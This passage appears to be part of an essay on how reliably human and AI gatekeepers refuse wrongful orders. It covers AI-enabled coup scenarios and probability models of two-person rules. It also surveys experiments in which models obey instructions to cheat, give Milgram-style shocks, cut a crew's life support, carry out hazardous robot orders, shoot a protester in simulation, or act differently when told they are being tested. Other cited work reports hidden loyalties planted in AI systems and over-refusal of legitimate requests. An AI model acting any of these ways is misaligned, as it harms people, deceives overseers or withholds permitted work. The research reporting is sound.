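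Yoon's plan failed partly because it needed pilots, soldiers and police to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. Anyone seizing power has so far had to rely on many people who could refuse to help, delay the plan or leak it. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists, a leader could dismiss those people instead of having to persuade or frighten them.

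They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that military and government AI systems put his or her orders above the law. Someone at an AI company could give systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and those systems might pass it on to the successors they help build. Or a small group could keep for itself AI systems that are far better than any others at planning, persuasion and hacking, and use them against everyone else.

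A coup does not need a whole army. A few hundred men from Alpha and its sister unit might have been enough to take the Russian parliament, and a leader who could replace just those men with machines would have got round the refusal that mattered most. This weakens the objection that armed forces will not soon hand over enough of their work, though generals have their own reasons not to buy robots that answer only to the president, and people would still have to supply and repair the machines. The argument concerns systems that would remove the officers who today approve strikes on an AI system's advice and can still say no.

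Machines might also refuse more reliably than people do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build AI systems that follow the law and will not help with a coup, and want outsiders to audit them for hidden loyalties. Such a system would not risk a career or execution by refusing. It could also prevent coups that begin with disobedience, as most military coups do. Soldiers who are free to disobey a president can also overthrow one, and the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup attempt included the defence minister.

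Whoever controls the system may be able to change what it refuses to do, whereas Yoon could not change Colonel Cho's conscience during the night. If thousands of robots run the same software, one altered instruction or hidden flaw could change how all of them behave at once, while human soldiers decide more or less separately. A machine's refusal is therefore only as dependable as the safeguards that stop a leader from changing it. Article 33 does not help, because it works by threatening to punish the person who obeys, and a robot cannot be imprisoned.

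How much would be lost depends on how often soldiers refuse, and famous cases are a poor guide to that. Arkhipov and Petrov became famous because the outcome was remarkable. Crews that obey routine orders get little attention, and governments have strong reasons to hide cases where soldiers obeyed terrible ones. Even Xu's refusal was known mainly from second-hand accounts until video of his trial leaked in 2025. Calculating a refusal rate would require knowing how many people received comparable orders, and nobody has that number for nearly all of these cases.

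The nuclear record is also biased, because a nuclear war might have left no historians to record that an officer had failed to refuse. Suppose that on 20 occasions a single officer really had been the last barrier to a nuclear war. If such officers refuse 99 times in 100, the chance that all 20 would have refused is about 82 per cent. If they refuse only nine times in ten, it is about 12 per cent. In either case, historians in a world that avoided war would find 20 refusals out of 20.

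## Making a gate more reliable than the person who keeps it

A gatekeeper who gives way to only 5 per cent of wrongful requests may seem dependable, but will probably press the button wrongly eventually if the requests keep coming. An organisation can add people, delays, training or machines to reduce that risk, but most of these measures also block some legitimate requests.

### Repeated attempts and shared failures

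If each attempt independently has a chance p of producing a wrongful press, the chance of at least one in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 per cent and 50 attempts, that is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

If two people must both agree, and each independently gives way to a request with probability p = 5 per cent, both give way with probability p², or 0.25 per cent. The risk of this happening at least once in 50 attempts falls to 1 − 0.9975⁵⁰, about 12 per cent.

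Two colleagues seldom fail independently, though. If each fails at a rate p, and a share s of those failures happens to both at once, the joint rate is roughly s × p + ((1 − s) × p)². When p is 5 per cent and s is a fifth, this comes to 1 per cent plus 0.16 per cent, or 1.16 per cent, and the risk over 50 attempts is about 44 per cent. Requiring the agreement of a third person with the same weakness would lower that risk only to about 40 per cent, because adding people doesn't reduce the shared 1 per cent.

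A single persuader, threat or workplace culture can make several people fail together. An argument that fools one operator will probably fool a colleague who had the same training and reads the same gauges. In Belfast, one threat made both key-holders comply. In 2014 a US Air Force investigation implicated 92 launch officers at Malmstrom base in Montana in cheating on a proficiency test, either by taking part or by knowing and keeping quiet. Officers who cover for each other are a weaker check on each other than the formula for independent people would give.

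A second check can also make everyone less careful. In August 2007 a crew at an air base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several teams should have inspected the missiles, but nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours.

Requiring more people to agree makes wrongful refusals more likely, because any one of them can block a valid request. If each of n people independently refuses a valid request with probability q, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For example, if two dam operators must agree to open the sluices and each wrongly refuses one valid request in ten, 19 per cent of valid requests will be blocked. The table compares four rules under the same assumption of independence.

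| Who must agree | Wrongful press on one attempt | At least one in 50 attempts | Valid request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 5% | 92% | 10% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 12% | 19% |
| All of three | 0.01% | 0.6% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 30% | 3% |

Letting any two of three operators decide produces fewer errors of both kinds than relying on one operator. But it gives an opponent three pairs to choose from, and shared failures weaken it as they weaken the other rules.

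### Second keys, delays and distance

Nobody can test the two-key rule for missiles with real launches, but hospitals offer some evidence. Many require a second nurse to check certain drugs. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at a children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses. The second nurse usually knew the first one's answer before checking it, and checks done this way did not detectably reduce errors compared with a single nurse checking alone. A two-person rule is therefore likely to work better if each person decides before learning the other's decision.

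A delay can help if something might change while the gatekeeper waits. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) compared American states before and after they changed their gun laws, and estimated that making buyers wait a few days for a gun reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent, presumably because some buyers calmed down. A gatekeeper who has been deceived may not change their mind just by waiting, so a delay should also give other people time to check the facts.

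Some indirect evidence supports keeping the persuader away from the person who decides. Far fewer of Milgram's participants continued to the final shock when the experimenter left the room, and an AI lost its lead over champion debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. But the restaurant hoaxes worked by telephone, so distance alone is not enough. A go-between may not be enough either, because the persuader can influence the go-between instead. In the Chinese hospital experiment, a chatbot that never contacted the doctors still changed what they prescribed by talking to their patients.

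### Feedback and practice

In the quiz experiments, prompt feedback made people much less likely to follow an AI adviser that had been wrong. Gatekeepers also need feedback because wrongful requests may be so rare that people stop noticing them. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

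In later experiments, Wolfe's team found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people spot rare targets afterwards. Airport security services use a related method, adding fictitious weapons to X-ray images and then telling the screener. A manager could plant wrongful requests among an operator's ordinary work, provided that approved ones are never carried out. This would train people to notice a bad request, but the experiments do not show whether it would help someone who notices one but is afraid to refuse.

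### People who object

Positive Peace Edits' *Milgram's lesser known experiments on conditions for dissent* lists dissenting peers among the conditions that most reduced obedience. Burger's later experiment found no such effect with one refuser, so a single objector may not be enough. Sincerity also seems to matter. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that sincere dissenters prompted other group members to think of more and better solutions than people playing devil's advocate did. An organisation might therefore get more from protecting anyone who objects than from appointing one person to object.

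The best-studied attempt to train people to speak up comes from aviation. In 1977 a KLM captain began take-off in fog at Tenerife without clearance. The flight engineer asked whether another airliner was still on the runway, but the captain dismissed the question. The planes collided, and 583 people died. The next year a United Airlines captain near Portland, Oregon, spent so long on a landing-gear problem that the plane ran out of fuel, although other crew members had mentioned how little was left. Ten people died.

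In a simulator experiment published in 1971 by C. R. Harper and colleagues, captains secretly pretended to become incapacitated during the approach to landing. About a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground because the first officer did not take over. In a real cockpit, a first officer who stays silent may die too, and so has more reason to speak up than someone guarding a distant valley.

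In 1981, United introduced a course in what became known as crew resource management, and other airlines followed. The training teaches captains to invite challenges and junior crew to make them. Some airlines use a set sequence in which a crew member states the problem, proposes a remedy, and takes control if the captain twice fails to respond. This gives crew members a practised way to stop obeying, which many of Milgram's participants may have lacked.

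Eduardo Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of this training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the review could not establish that it prevented accidents. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but better aircraft and warning systems also contributed. There is therefore good evidence that training changes how often people speak up, but weaker evidence that this saves lives. The evidence also comes from an industry that agreed on what counts as a mistake, whereas when someone objects to a strike or a launch, colleagues may dispute whether anything is wrong.

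### An AI that warns the gatekeeper

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that watches a person's conversation with another AI and privately warns the person if the other AI seems manipulative. The 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI assistant's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding program read, which business strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate.

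People made the choice the hostile assistant wanted 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. Some would have made that choice anyway, so the first figure overstates how many the assistant persuaded, but the difference is strong evidence that the warnings worked. The warden reduced the assistant's success by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the tasks and by 19 points in the hiring task, where the reduction could be due to chance.

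The warden also made people reject honest help. When the assistant had no hidden goal, people made the appropriate decision 8.6 points less often with a warden than without one. In the investment task, for example, the warden sometimes treated sound advice about expected returns as possible manipulation. Some of its caution was useful, though. When the warden warned people about sharing a folder, they usually offered only the files the assistant needed instead of refusing outright. A gatekeeper may sometimes be able to do the same by approving a smaller action that can be undone.

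Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common hostile conversations are. Half of those in the experiment were hostile. If only 10 in 1,000 were, and the average effects stayed the same, the warden would prevent three or four wrongful decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrongful decision does more than about 24 times as much harm as spoiling a good one. Flooding a valley might easily be that harmful, but choosing a poor investment fund probably would not be.

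The warden in the human experiment was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the assistant, Gemini 3 Flash. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which AI models replaced the participants. A warden no more capable than the simulated participant it protected cut the hostile assistant's success from 34.7 to 13.5 per cent, and one as capable as the assistant cut it to 10.8 per cent. This suggests that a warden may help even against a more capable persuader, although the simulated participants were a poor guide to how real people behaved. The assistant also never saw the warden's private warnings, so it had little chance to argue against them. Gatekeepers who learn to trust a warden also depend on whoever controls it.

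### Would a machine refuse more reliably?

In the most direct comparison, AI models were worse gatekeepers than people, even though they have no family to threaten and do not get tired. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had volunteers write instructions for an agent, which was either a person or an AI model. In one task, the agent reported die rolls, and higher numbers earned more money. In the other, the agent declared income, part of which would go to the Red Cross as a tax.

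People followed roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now old) followed about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. The people had written instructions from a stranger and no experimenter in the room to keep telling them to continue, so they may have found refusing easier than Milgram's participants did.

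In the die task, three of the four models still usually cheated when the researchers added a general reminder about fairness. In the tax task, the same reminder made every model except Llama mostly honest, if it came at the end of the user's instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting in that position worked best in both tasks. Such a ban is a limited safeguard for a gate, because whoever writes it has to foresee the particular wrongful request.

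Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested 11 openly available models. Each model played the teacher in Milgram's experiment, with 12 shock buttons and an experimenter who urged it on up to five times. In the version closest to Milgram's, the model pressed the last button in 65 of 330 runs, or about 20 per cent. Three small models, gpt-oss-20B, LFM2-24B and Gemma 3n, accounted for 63 of those runs. Versions of DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, GLM and Kimi never pressed it in that version.

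Most of those models still pressed several buttons before stopping. Kimi-K2.5 never reached the last button in any version but got to about the fifth on average, while MiniMax-M2.5 usually stopped at the first or second. Like Milgram's count, a count of final shocks makes a model look safer than it would be at a gate where one press is enough.

Two details of the software had a large effect. When the researchers deleted the models' earlier comments and kept only the record of what they had pressed, the number of runs that reached the last button rose from 65 to 105. For DeepSeek-V3, it rose from 0 to 18 of 30 runs. Keeping a model's earlier comments in the record may therefore help it refuse later. The program also discarded replies in the wrong format and asked again, and some models tended to ignore the format when they refused. A safer program would treat such replies as refusals.

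A study at the University of Haifa found much more obedience. Ziv Ben-Zion, one of the researchers, told CTech (*The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*) that the models went to 450 volts in 79 per cent of 80 runs, and afterwards rated the stronger shocks as less moral. The models were two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Kimi. If the runs were divided equally among them, each model must have reached 450 volts at least three times. When a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human, which may have made the task seem more like fiction. The gap between 20 and 79 per cent suggests that no single figure describes how obedient language models are, as is also true of people.

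### Authority and rules

Other experiments put models in situations closer to ordinary work. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and told them of a legal rule favouring certified suppliers, who cost nearly twice as much. Overall, the models complied between 43.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time. When the rule was a plain command and nobody mentioned a penalty, ten of the 12 always or nearly always complied, and the other two complied at least 83 per cent of the time.

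Mentioning a small fine that the company was unlikely to pay cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100 to 34 per cent, perhaps because the model then treated the rule as something the company could pay to break. Pressure from managers also caused many violations. The model mentioned the rule while explaining its choice in 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations, so someone reading the explanations could have caught most of the violations.

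In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), claims of authority reduced models' compliance with rules by nearly 49 per cent on average, more than any other kind of pressure. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a test of six models in which those playing subordinates were more likely than those playing superiors to go along with harmful requests. Missile crews check orders against a code instead of trusting the voice that gives them. A machine gatekeeper needs a similar check, preferably in separate software that no conversation can influence.

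### The newest models

Newer models resist some wrongful requests much better than older ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder than GPT-5.6 Sol to talk out of its safety rules, including in long exchanges. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) tested whether hostile instructions could make models shut down a simulated crew's life support. GPT-6 almost never began the shutdown, but Grok 4.7 carried it out in every trial where the instruction seemed to come from a trusted source.

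A model that refuses in one setting may comply in another. The testing firm Robocurve connected models to robot arms and gave them plainly hazardous orders, such as to stab a baby doll or push a screwdriver into a toaster. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 of 100 orders and refused none. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 orders to stab the doll, which could not be hurt, but none of the other 80, which included real fire and electrical hazards.

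Models can also press the button without being ordered to. *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes simulations in which five models controlled an armed delivery robot. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the robot's way. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra never fired.

In another scenario, GPT-5.6 shot in seven runs in ten, but in only one in ten when told it was in a simulation. In the life-support tests, some models wrote that the setting was a simulation and shut the equipment down anyway. Tests of machines therefore have the same problem as Milgram's experiments, where some participants had doubts, because nobody can be sure how a model would act if it believed the danger was real.

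### Wrongful refusals by machines

A machine that refuses often may still be a poor gatekeeper. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 versions of language models for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time, often after acknowledging what was wrong with the rule. In the military scenarios of *WARBENCH* (2026), GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but scored lower on compliance with the law when it did answer.

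Armed forces may not want a machine that refuses. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models rejected up to 98.2 per cent of legitimate military questions, and argues for specialised models that never refuse. Soldiers need answers to such questions, but a model trained never to refuse can't serve as a gatekeeper, so any check on its use would have to come from somewhere else.

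### Panels of machines, and mixed pairs

Adding more machines may help very little if they are copies of the same model. Suppose two copies each press wrongly 5 per cent of the time and share nine-tenths of their failures. The risk that both press wrongly on the same attempt at least once in 50 attempts is about 90 per cent, compared with a 92 per cent risk of at least one wrong press from a single copy. Different models can also influence each other. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models went along with a stated norm 80 to 88 per cent of the time. They did so about as readily when a few peers had mentioned it casually as when executives had ordered it.

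Extra machine reviewers can also hold up valid requests. In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) gave eight models, mostly small or older ones, requests based on real incidents in fields such as aviation and emergency management. The models had to comply, refuse or pass each request to a higher authority. Models deciding alone passed on 3.79 per cent of the requests they should have settled themselves. When three reviewers, each looking for a different kind of risk, advised the deciding model, that figure rose to 28.27 per cent and average accuracy fell from 59 to 55 per cent.

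A person and a machine may be more reliable together than two people or two machines, because they are likely to fail for different reasons. A threat to someone's family would not work on the machine, and a hidden instruction that misleads the machine might not affect the person. If each presses wrongly 5 per cent of the time, but only a twentieth of those failures have a shared cause, the chance that both press wrongly together at least once in 50 attempts is about 21 per cent. That twentieth is an assumption, and the share would rise quickly if the person saw the machine's answer first and tended to follow it. The person should therefore record a decision before seeing the machine's, and neither should be able to press alone.
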